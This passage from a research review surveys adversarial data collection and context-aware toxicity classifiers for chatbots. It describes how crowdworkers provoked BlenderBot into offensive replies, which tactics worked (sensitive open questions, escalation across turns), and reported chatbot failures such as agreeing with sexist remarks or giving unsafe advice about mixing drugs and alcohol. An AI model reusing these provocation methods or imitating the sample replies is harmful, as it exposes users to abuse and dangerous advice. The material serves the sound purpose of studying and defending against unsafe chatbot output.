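Context made fastText worse because fastText averages all the words without distinguishing the reply from the rest of the conversation, so the reply has less weight. Context improved BERT by 3.7 points without the markers and by 7.4 with them.

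These are averages of five training runs, which varied by one to three points. Without context, the two BERT versions differ by 2.2 points, even though the markers have nothing to separate when there is only a reply. A difference of about 2 points could therefore be noise, so the gain of 3.7 points is rather weak evidence and the gain of 7.4 is more convincing. Later studies of context used other kinds of conversation and often found smaller benefits.

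### Weaknesses in the test

Each round's test set had only 100 offensive messages. The adversarial classifier caught 50 of the 100 from the third round, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall on that round is about 40% to 60%.

A more serious problem is that the safe and offensive messages came from different tasks. The safe ones were small talk about jobs, pets and hobbies between people trying to be pleasant, while the offensive ones came from workers trying to win a game. A classifier could score well by recognising ConvAI2 small talk, without learning much about what makes a message offensive. This would help explain why BERT reached an F1 of 59.0 on the conversational replies without seeing the conversation, even though earlier classifiers had marked every offensive reply as safe. Some of the replies may also have been rude in ways the earlier classifiers missed, and the published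 results are not enough to separate the two explanations. In a real chatbot, the safe messages would include angry complaints, jokes and accounts of abuse, so precision would probably be lower.

### Looking for both kinds of mistake

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) avoided several of these problems in a study of hate speech, which it defined as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender. The study used 20 trained annotators instead of crowdworkers. They worked for up to four months and produced 41,255 messages over four rounds. They tried to make the classifier both miss hateful messages and flag harmless ones, and 46% of the final dataset was harmless.

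From the second round on, half of the messages were edited copies of others. An annotator changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label, for example by negating an attack on Muslims or redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. A classifier can't label both versions correctly using only the words they share.

The first classifier was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on 468,928 messages from 11 existing datasets. It got 54.7% of the first-round messages wrong. The error rate fell to 34.3% in the second round, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. Between the first and last rounds, errors on harmless messages fell from 64.6% to 23.7%, and errors on hateful ones from 49.2% to 31.7%. Unlike with the Wikipedia comments, recognising more hate did not require flagging more harmless messages.

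The error rate may have stopped falling because the annotators were also getting better at beating the classifier. But the last retraining added little even on a fixed set of test messages from the fourth round, raising the macro-F1 score from 74.8 to 76.0. The first classifier scored 60.9 on the same messages.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran their classifiers on HateCheck, the set of short functional tests. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Perspective's accuracy was 77% overall, but only 48% on the harmless messages. The comparison favours the last classifier, because the researchers gave annotators in the second round a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of them.

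The project also exposed problems with using people as attackers. Some annotators found a sentence that worked and submitted it repeatedly with a different group's name each time, until the researchers banned such templates. A classifier performed substantially worse on messages by annotators whose work was not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly learned how particular people write. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from new annotators. The same effect could have inflated the scores of Dinan and colleagues, whose training and test messages came from the same rounds of crowdwork.

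The dataset is still in use. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) uses it, under the name DynaHate, to train and test newer detectors.

### Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers turned this kind of data collection into a public website, Dynabench, in September 2020. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the aim was to measure how easily people can fool an AI system, instead of relying on a fixed test that models soon do well on. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a visitor writes a message and immediately sees the model's answer and confidence. The site can also show which words influenced the answer most. Other people then check the messages that fooled the model. One of the site's first four tasks came from the project of Vidgen and colleagues. The other three were question answering,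 judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Kiela and colleagues accepted several objections to their method. People trying to fool a model may write unnatural messages, and the data may be too specific to one model's weaknesses. Annotators might also focus so heavily on the latest weakness that the model loses what it learned in earlier rounds. The researchers recommended targeting several different models, mixing in ordinary data and keeping the old tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) similarly warns that using many adversarial examples may give too much weight to rare cases.

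Cost is another drawback, since many attempts fail and people have to check those that succeed. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an adversarial example at about $1 for one dataset, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. They hoped adversarial tests would be worth the money because they would stay difficult for longer. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later took over the site, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples.

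### Does it help with ordinary messages?

The best evidence on this question comes from other language tasks. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either with a model to fool or without one, using the same pool of passages. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on the other questions, but worse across 12 datasets from other sources. Random assignment makes it unlikely that different writers or subjects caused the difference.

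In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. One group of workers had no model to fool, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test used questions that experts wrote without trying to fool any model.

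After four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20, data from the constantly retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues calculated that buying fewer of them was still better value. By the 20th round, the workers' sentences had become longer, more varied and grammatically more complex.

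If toxicity detection behaves in the same way, three or four rounds may be too few to get the main benefit. But it may well behave differently, because the 20 rounds covered only ten passages, which the workers could explore far more thoroughly than anyone could explore all the ways of being offensive. On datasets with other passages, the adversarial training gave no advantage.

More rounds may not always help, either. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) that when people alternate between collecting a model's errors and retraining it, progress can stall after only three rounds. Their results are worse if some labels are wrong, for example because annotators disagree. This is a particular concern for toxicity, because a message that fools a classifier may be a subtle insult, but it may also be one that most people would consider harmless. In the second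 case, retraining on the message teaches the classifier one worker's unusual opinion.

### When the classifier changes but the test doesn't

An adversarial test is hardest for the models it was written to fool. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) applied PaLM 62B, a language model with 62 billion parameters, to the 2019 datasets. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only ten vectors that they placed before each message.

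| Classifier | Single adversarial messages | Replies in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24,000 training examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PaLM, up to 12 examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, trained on 80 examples | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM, trained on 2,000 examples | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The F1 of 0.91 is a large improvement, but nobody had written these messages to fool PaLM. A new group of workers who could see PaLM's classifications might have quickly found other weaknesses. The larger model could also have learned to distinguish ConvAI2 small talk from the workers' messages. Training on 2,000 examples would help it do that, so the improvement may overstate how much better it recognized offensive language.

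Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a way to measure how a test loses its difficulty. For each question, they estimate the chance that a skilled person will answer correctly and subtract the chance that a skilled model will. They then correct for ambiguous questions, on which experts disagree, and for how well the question separates stronger from weaker participants:

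score = (person's chance − model's chance) / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + separation)

A positive score means the question is harder for models than for people. Sung and colleagues calculated this score for four adversarial sets of factual questions and claims, using models from 2020 to 2024. Two of the sets had negative scores from 2022 onwards, so skilled models did better on them than skilled people. The set with the highest score in 2020 had lost much of its difficulty by 2024.

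In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people who build adversarial datasets often complained that the ones they had reused covered a narrow range of harms and wordings. Those who had collected new attacks from people credited the participants' creativity for the variety, though one warned that no collection is representative because attacks are "kind of a moving target". In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that widely used adversarial safety datasets rely too heavily on words with obvious negative associations, which real attackers would have reason to avoid. The 2019 workers dropped most of their swear words in the first round because they could see that swearing didn't work.

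Recent projects try to get more variety by changing who takes part. *Adversarial Arena* proposes collecting data through competitions, because data generated by language models alone often lacks diversity. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a system that lets volunteers, hired specialists and members of the public write test prompts alongside the organisation's staff. Contributors must qualify first, as a precaution against careless or mislabelled examples, which can make retraining fail.

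## 2018 to 2022: why a reply has to be judged with its conversation

A chatbot that answers "I agree with you" may be endorsing a recipe or a racist remark, and a classifier that reads only the reply cannot tell which. The 2019 crowdworkers exploited this weakness by writing insults that depended on the rest of the conversation. Chatbots can produce similar replies without anyone trying to fool a classifier.

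### Three ways a chatbot can go wrong

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names three kinds of failure. In one, the "instigator effect", the bot itself starts the abuse, as Tay did. A classifier can often recognise this from the reply alone, but not always. The social chatbot Alana once read out a news story that said Santa Claus was "definitely dead", and whether that is a problem depends on whether a child is listening.

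In the "yea-sayer effect", the bot agrees with a harmful message or responds to it badly. The researchers also call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating the user's words as questions. Microsoft's Zo, for example, replied "Heck women:(" to someone who claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work.

In the "impostor effect", the bot gives unsafe advice on subjects such as medicine, self-harm or emergencies. In one study, a participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then. Siri's reply was not rude, but the study classed the potential harm as death.

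Cleaning the training data may help with the first of these failures, but Dinan and colleagues argued that the other two require the bot to recognise a dangerous situation. They cited *#MeToo Alexa* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018), which tested how chatbots respond to sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Bots that had learned from conversations sometimes seemed to flirt and sometimes responded aggressively. Cercas Curry and Rieser had trained one of these bots themselves on "clean" data, and they concluded that biased data was not the cause. However, they had cleaned the data partly by automatic means, so some abuse may have remained.

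### What people say to chatbots

For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) studied 6,837 messages that people sent to three bots. Alana v2 chatted with people through Amazon's Alexa, CarbonBot tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights, and the third was an online version of ELIZA. Eight gender studies students rated the messages from 1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive). They could also read the bot's previous message and one earlier turn from each side.

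| Bot | Messages | Share of ratings below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | 2,652 | 27.2% |
| CarbonBot | 1,515 | 6.7% |
| ELIZA | 2,670 | 21.2% |

The researchers used lists of profanities and hateful terms to select conversations with Alana and ELIZA, so those two rates are probably higher than normal. They included all of CarbonBot's conversations, so its rate of 6.7% is a better measure of how often people abuse a bot, though only for one bot with a narrow purpose. Dinan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 5% to 30% of messages to chatbots are abusive.

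These figures are much higher than the 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues' raters considered personal attacks. The comparison doesn't prove that people abuse bots more than they abuse one another, though they may well do so, because the students counted any impolite message as abusive, while the Wikipedia raters were looking for attacks and harassment.

There is better evidence that the type of abuse differs. In *ConvAbuse*, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the bot, whereas 47% of the abusive tweets in the 2019 OffensEval data were aimed at the other person in the conversation. Sexual harassment accounted for 40% of the *ConvAbuse* labels for type of abuse, sexism for 19% and attacks on the bot's intelligence for 12%. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual and sexist abuse than the other bots. Cercas Curry and colleagues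 worry that the abuse imitates the harassment of women, and that bots with female personas reinforce sexist stereotypes when they respond submissively. They do not argue that insulting a machine is wrong in itself.

A classifier trained on other kinds of text may have few examples of this abuse. BERT reached a macro-F1 of 88.9 when trained on the chatbot messages, but only 83.7 when trained on a similar number of Wikipedia comments. Training on about 40 times as many Wikipedia comments almost made up the difference, raising the score to 88.4.

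### How often people and bots agree with abuse

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often chatbots agree with offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit discussions, choosing half of them because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. Two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, each added a reply to every discussion. Five crowdworkers then labelled whether each message was offensive, meaning toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, and whether it agreed with the earlier messages, disagreed or was neutral.

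People expressed agreement in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment often don't reply to it. Suppose 100 people read such a comment and only 20 agree with it. If 10 of those 20 reply, but only 14 of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 24 replies, or 42%, express agreement. A model trained on these replies would learn from the 42% rate, even though only 20% of readers agreed, because its training data leaves out everyone who didn't reply.

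DialoGPT's developers left discussions that contained offensive phrases out of its training data, but it still gave 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 discussions, compared with GPT-3's 389. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, so a list of bad words would have missed nearly all of them. Profanity appeared in 40% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66% of those by Reddit users.

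Agreement and disagreement are also difficult to label. Crowdworkers labeling them had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22, and the best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.53.

The researchers were more successful at detecting offensive messages. On replies, a classifier built from DialoGPT, which read the whole discussion, had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for BERT, which read one message at a time. But the DialoGPT classifier also did better on opening messages (0.74 to 0.60), which have no context before them. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from its pre-training on Reddit rather than from context.

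### A wider range of unsuitable replies

A reply can be unsuitable for a chatbot without being toxic in the usual sense. In *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020) call a reply "malevolent" if it comes from negative emotion, inappropriate behaviour or unethical values. Their 17 categories include threats and blame, but also jealousy, deceit, invasion of privacy ("What's your password?") and detachment ("Get away from me"). They surveyed 30 people who had used chatbots, and on average the participants agreed that a reply in any of these categories would make them unwilling to continue the conversation.

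The researchers then labelled 6,000 two-person Twitter conversations containing 31,380 messages. About a third of the messages were malevolent, far more than on Twitter as a whole, because the researchers had used a word list and a classifier to choose many of the conversations. One of their examples, "hmm that's what you sound like tho", is harmless in reply to "I'm a little tired" but not in reply to a racial stereotype.

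Context helped much less than such examples suggest. Giving BERT up to three earlier messages raised its macro-F1 from 80.4 to 81.9 for separating malevolent messages from the rest, and from 55.6 to 58.0 for assigning messages to the detailed categories. Only the second improvement was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also found that context slightly lowered the scores for some categories, perhaps because the earlier messages sometimes confused the classifier.

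### Replies that are unsafe only in context

In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) created DiaSafety, a dataset in which context should matter for every unsafe reply. They began with six ways a reply that seems safe on its own can be unsafe in a conversation.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Offending the user | The user calls the bot a troll, and it answers, "Aren't you?" |
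| Ignoring a risk | The user mentions suicide, and the bot treats it as a reasonable choice. |
| Unauthorised expertise | The user asks about a symptom of pneumonia, and the bot answers as if it were a doctor. |
| Agreeing with toxicity | The user praises someone for using violence, and the bot agrees. |
| Biased opinion | The user will fly over Cape Verde, and the bot guesses that its people are lazy. |
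| Continuing a sensitive topic | The user asks about a politician, and the bot calls him a liar. |

This definition of "unsafe" is much broader than toxicity, since it includes medical advice, which can be polite and even correct. The researchers left the last category out of the dataset because people disagree too much about which topics are sensitive.

DiaSafety contains 11,492 message-reply pairs, 5,181 of them unsafe. The pairs came from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. Crowdworkers first read each reply alone, and the researchers discarded any that seemed unsafe. For three of the categories, workers then judged the reply together with the message before it. For medical advice and agreement with toxicity, the researchers used classifiers to label most of the pairs and had people check a sample.

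They fine-tuned RoBERTa, the successor to BERT, with and without the user's message. The table gives F1 for each category.

| Kind of reply | Reply alone | With the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| Offending the user | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignoring a risk | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Unauthorised expertise | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agreeing with toxicity | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Biased opinion | 48.6 | 66.0 |
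| Average | 70.6 | 84.0 |

Context raised the average by 13.4 points. But the average without context was 70.6, which is high given that the labels are supposed to depend on the message the classifier was not shown. The replies probably contained other clues, such as signs of where they came from. For example, many of the unsafe medical replies came from a collection of online consultations, while some of the safe replies to distressed people came from a collection of empathetic conversations. A classifier could score well by recognising those sources. The score of 94.5 for agreement may also be too high, because it partly measures how well one classifier reproduces another's labels.

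Existing filters did badly. When Perspective scored only the replies, its F1 for unsafe ones was 11.5, compared with 48.1 for random guessing. Adding the user's message raised this to 57.7, but the F1 for safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8. Perspective gave the combined text a high score if either part was toxic, regardless of how the reply related to the message, so it could flag a bot for objecting to abuse as well as for agreeing with it.

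Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier, which does read the conversation, scored 55.9 on unsafe replies, and a later one by Xu and colleagues scored 61.8. Sun and colleagues think these classifiers learned to ignore context because they could recognise many of the offensive replies in their training data without it. Sun and colleagues' own classifier scored 84.7, but they trained it on DiaSafety, so the comparison favours it.

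They also recommend checking each reply twice, first alone for obvious abuse and then with the user's message. Using this method on three chatbots, they found that Facebook's Blenderbot was the safest overall but tended to agree with toxic messages. They suggest this tendency was a side effect of training it to show empathy. Larger versions of the bots were not safer than smaller ones.

### Comment threads gave a different result

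In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had already tested the value of context on Wikipedia's talk pages and found little benefit. They gave 250 randomly chosen comments to two groups of crowdworkers. One group read each comment alone, and the other also read the previous comment and the title of the discussion.

The majority label differed between the groups for only 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these seemed toxic only with context, and four only without it. The 5.2% figure may overestimate the effect of context, because two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even if they had read the same text.

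To train classifiers, the researchers labelled another 20,000 comments, half with context and half without. They tried several ways of giving a classifier the previous comment, but none consistently improved its performance. BERT's area under the ROC curve was 75.9% without the previous comment and between 73.3% and 74.6% with it. Perspective's rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when they added the previous comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

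The test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments. Most of those were presumably toxic with or without context.

A larger study produced almost the same share of changed labels. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had new raters label 10,000 comments from news sites with the previous comment shown. Other people had already labelled the same comments without context. The majority label changed for 5.3% of them. In one example, "Keep the hell out" seems rude until the reader learns that someone had just asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in its name.

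Work on Twitter led to a similar figure less directly. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had the same group of people label tweets twice, first without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets. About 12% of the labels changed. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reviewed each change and judged that context had been necessary in only 55% of them. The others were mistakes in one of the two rounds or unclear cases. About 6.6% of tweets therefore depended on context, though only one person made these judgments.

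In different studies, context made Wikipedia comments seem more toxic on balance, but news comments and tweets less toxic. Among tweets whose labels changed with context, 81% went from toxic to harmless. Many of those tweets used swear words for emphasis in friendly or neutral conversations, such as one about a basketball team.

### How both findings can be true

DiaSafety contains only unsafe replies that depend on context, while ordinary comment threads contain few such messages. This difference alone could make the same classifiers perform very differently on the two.

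Suppose that 5% of the messages in a comment thread depend on context, compared with 40% in a chat. These shares are invented. A classifier that reads each message alone correctly labels 90% of ordinary messages but only 30% of those that depend on context. A classifier that also reads the conversation correctly labels 75% of the messages that depend on context, but its accuracy on ordinary messages drops to 89% because the extra text occasionally misleads it.

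| | Message alone | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87.0% | 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 75 = 88.3% | 1.3 points |
| Chat | 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 30 = 66.0% | 0.60 × 89 + 0.40 × 75 = 83.4% | 17.4 points |

If q is the share of messages that depend on context, the gain in percentage points is:

gain = 45q − (1 − q)

In this example, context makes the classifier worse if q is below about 2.2%. A small share also leaves a classifier with few examples to learn how to use context from, so in practice the benefit in a comment thread could be even smaller than 1.3 points.

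Xenos and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Giving Perspective the previous comment did not visibly change its average error across all 10,000 comments. But it clearly reduced the error on comments where context had changed the share of raters who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues compared classifiers on several kinds of conversation. They tried three ways of combining the earlier messages with the one to be classified, and the table gives the best method's F1 on each dataset.

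| Messages to classify | Message alone | Best with context |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Crowdworkers' replies from 2019 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Conversations between people and bots | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Reddit posts | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Abusive Reddit posts that needed context | 0.562 | 0.681 |

The only large gain was on abusive Reddit posts for which the raters had said they needed context. The classifier caught 52% of these, up from 39%. All the posts in that test were abusive, so false positives were impossible, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 1. The test therefore doesn't show how many extra harmless posts the classifier would flag.

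The result for the 2019 replies weakens the earlier evidence that context helps. Dinan and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.4 points from context, but here a classifier without context scored about as well as their best classifier with it. Better training on the reply alone may provide much of the gain that seemed to come from context.

Context does not always help in chats, either. In *ConvAbuse*, BERT's macro-F1 was 88.9 without context, 89.0 with the bot's previous message and 88.2 with three earlier messages. Only 16% of the abuse in that dataset was implicit, and a direct insult to a bot is usually clear on its own. A filter for users' messages may therefore need context less often than a filter for a bot's replies, which can be harmful simply because they agree with the user.

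Developers who want more training examples that depend on context can use a model to find them. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict, from the comment alone, how much context would change people's judgment of it. They applied it to about two million comments and had people label the 250 with the highest predictions. These included clearly more context-dependent comments than a random sample of the same size.

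### Harm that builds up over many turns

Each conversation in DiaSafety consists of a single message and a reply, but some harm takes much longer to develop. Suppose a lonely user mentions a friend who hasn't called, and the bot says, "Maybe they don't care about you as much as I do." This is tactless if the bot says it once, but if it says something similar every evening for a month, it may persuade the user to give up their friends. A classifier that reads only the last three messages can't distinguish the two cases.

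Adding up the scores of all the messages penalises people for having long conversations. Ten worrying replies with a toxicity score of 0.3 each add up to 3, but so do 60 harmless ones with a score of 0.05 each. Averaging has the opposite problem, because friendly replies dilute a single vicious one, just as harmless words dilute an insult in fastText.

Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless messages is:

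1 − 0.968²⁰ = 48%

A classifier could instead read the whole conversation, but early models could process only a limited amount of text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program has to cut off the rest. When Anuchitanukul and colleagues joined all the messages into one text, F1 on a collection of Reddit conversations about hate speech fell from 0.803 to 0.669. They attributed the drop to this limit.

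Alternatively, they used BERT to turn each earlier message into a separate vector. They then either added the vectors or passed them in order through a GRU, a kind of recurrent network, and gave the classifier the result with a vector for the latest message. Adding the vectors discards the order of the messages, so a conversation that grows steadily more hostile looks the same as one that calms down. A GRU preserves some of the order, but on the same Reddit conversations the GRU version scored 0.809, barely better than a classifier that read only the latest message.

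People also find long conversations hard to label. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers tended to ignore the context completely if they had to read more than the previous comment. The researchers therefore showed them only that comment and the discussion title. To make sure the crowdworkers read the previous comment, they asked whether it was more or less toxic than the new one. Without such a check, labels for a long conversation may reflect only its last message, and a classifier trained on them would learn to ignore the rest.

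## 2020 to 2021: people provoke the chatbot and a filter checks its replies

In the 2019 experiment, people tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. In 2020, Xu and colleagues instead had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot and try to make it reply offensively, then used the conversations to train a better filter for its replies.

Their main bot was Facebook's BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained first on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then on smaller collections of friendly conversations. It was pleasant in ordinary chat but had no protection against hostile users.

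### Fourteen messages to provoke a bot

Each conversation had 14 messages, seven from each side, and the worker went first. The worker had to converse naturally while trying to get unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under 50%, or at least 50%. The first answer counted as a vote for "safe" and the other three as votes for "unsafe".

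At least three other workers then labelled each message as safe, hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or another kind of offence. They first had to pass a test of at least ten questions.

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives the exact rule for combining these votes. A bot's reply is labelled "offensive" if at least half of the raters, including the worker who provoked it, marked it as unsafe. If the worker chose "under 10%" and one of the three checkers also considers the reply unsafe, the vote is two to two and the label is "offensive". If none of the checkers does, the label is "safe".

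The one exception is that if the worker chose "at least 50%", the reply counts as offensive even if all the checkers disagree. The researchers gave this answer extra weight because people follow a conversation more closely when they take part in it. But the worker was also trying to provoke the bot, and may have been too ready to judge its replies offensive.

The checkers agreed on whether a message was offensive with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, slightly higher than the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

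The researchers collected a dataset of 5,784 conversations, containing 78,874 messages, and called it Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote about a third of those. The published counts imply that roughly a quarter of the bots' replies and just over half of the workers' messages were offensive. In 79% of the conversations, the worker got at least one offensive reply. These rates cover a mix of bots, including some that already had a filter and one that had been deliberately trained to be hostile.

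### What makes a provocation work

Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which was of little use to the researchers because existing classifiers easily recognised swearing. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After the change, the odds that the checkers would find a bot's reply offensive rose by about 21%, and the odds that the worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%.

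Across the whole collection, however, bots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and only 12.9% of the harmless ones. Both findings can be true because many of the harmless messages were probably small talk, which didn't provoke offensive replies.

Workers also became more successful as a conversation went on. The researchers measured this with logistic regression, which here estimates the chance p that a reply is offensive:

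log (p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.14 × position in the conversation + 0.04 × tasks done so far + other terms

The odds are p / (1 − p), and each further message multiplies them by e^0.14, or 1.15. The bot's first reply is the 2nd message and its last is the 14th, so the odds grow by a factor of e^(0.14 × 12), or about 5.4, from the first reply to the last. A bot with a 10% chance of giving an offensive first reply would have a 37% chance of giving an offensive last one.

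Xu and colleagues think this is because workers discovered the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to. Some of the increase may have occurred simply because the workers' own messages became more offensive as the conversation continued, and bots often answered insults with insults.

Experience with earlier bots also helped, though less. Ten more completed tasks multiplied the odds by about 1.5. People who came back for more tasks had already been better at provoking the bot on their first attempt. Letting people repeat the task therefore produces more offensive replies for the same money. It may also fill the dataset with the favourite methods of a few people, a problem that Vidgen and colleagues met in their hate speech project. Other researchers replaced the workers with programs that write provocations.

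### Training the filter

The researchers put their classifiers into a safety layer, which checked both sides of the conversation and usually offered to change the subject if it found a problem. In one test conversation, a user boasted of making fun of old people for being gross. Without the safety layer, the bot agreed that they were gross and added that it liked playing with its dogs in the park. With it, the bot suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

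The researchers built the classifiers by fine-tuning transformers pretrained on Reddit. The table gives their F1 scores for offensive messages on three test sets.

| Classifier | Provoked conversations | Wikipedia comments | Adversarial messages from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 classifier that reads context | 48.3 | 81.2 | 51.4 |
| Newer classifier, same training data | 61.0 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Larger, with automatically labelled data added | 61.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
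| Trained on provoked conversations, message alone | 78.3 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Trained on provoked conversations, with context | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

Training on the provoked conversations raised F1 from 61.5 to 80.8 on new conversations of the same kind, with no real loss on the other tests. The classifier that read each message alone scored 78.3, so context accounted for only 2.5 points of the improvement. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial data mattered most.

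That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of provocation. The new data was also the only training data that included bots' replies, and it came from the same task as the test. A control like the one in the 2019 experiment would have used labelled conversations in which nobody was trying to provoke the bot.

Most of the benefit of context came from a single earlier message. On the validation set, F1 was 76.6 for the message alone, 80.0 with one earlier message, 80.6 with three and 80.4 with five. F1 fell when the classifier received much more or less context than it had in training. A classifier trained on single messages dropped to 66.5 when given three earlier messages as well, and one trained with three earlier messages dropped to 67.9 without them.

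### Safety under attack and the cost to conversation

To compare complete chatbots, the researchers set aside 180 conversations in which people had provoked a bot, 30 from each of six bots. Each bot being tested wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

The researchers also measured how engaging the bots were, since an overcautious bot can be safe but dull. People read two ordinary conversations, one with a protected bot and one with the original, and chose which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with. A result of 50% means they had no preference overall.

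| Protection | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to the original bot | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier, same training data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Topic classifier alone | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
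| Bot trained on substituted replies | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |

The classifier trained on provoked conversations let through 10 unacceptable replies out of 180, so 94.4% were acceptable. Raters thought most people would object to one of the 10, compared with 22 of the original bot's replies. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 94.4% figure is about 90% to 97%.

This filter also interrupted ordinary chat less than the older ones. If its interruptions are independent, a user has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one interruption in 20 replies, compared with 63% for the 2019 classifier. People preferred the original bot 53% to 47%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better training data therefore reduced both kinds of mistake at once, which changing the threshold could not have done.

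But the test conversations did not come from the bot with the new filter, so nobody had been trying to beat that filter. Workers who could see that bot's replies might have found its weaknesses within a few messages, as they did with other bots. In one failure, a user only had to ask whether the bot had a least favourite country. It answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the filter let this through.

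The figures for ordinary chat may also be too favourable. They come from paid workers having friendly conversations, few of whom probably described abuse or grief, so the 0.3% rate is a poor guide to how often the filter would interrupt someone who needed to talk about those things.

The topic classifier, trained on data from Reddit communities devoted to these subjects, looked for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or dating. An ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of a set of messages from conversations on these topics, so the two classifiers detected different things. Avoiding the topics made the bot safer, but the topic classifier, used alone, was the only filter in the table that made people significantly less willing to talk to the bot. Combining it with a safety classifier caused no measurable drop in willingness, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

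### Changing the bot instead of checking it

A separate filter takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to make the bot itself less offensive.

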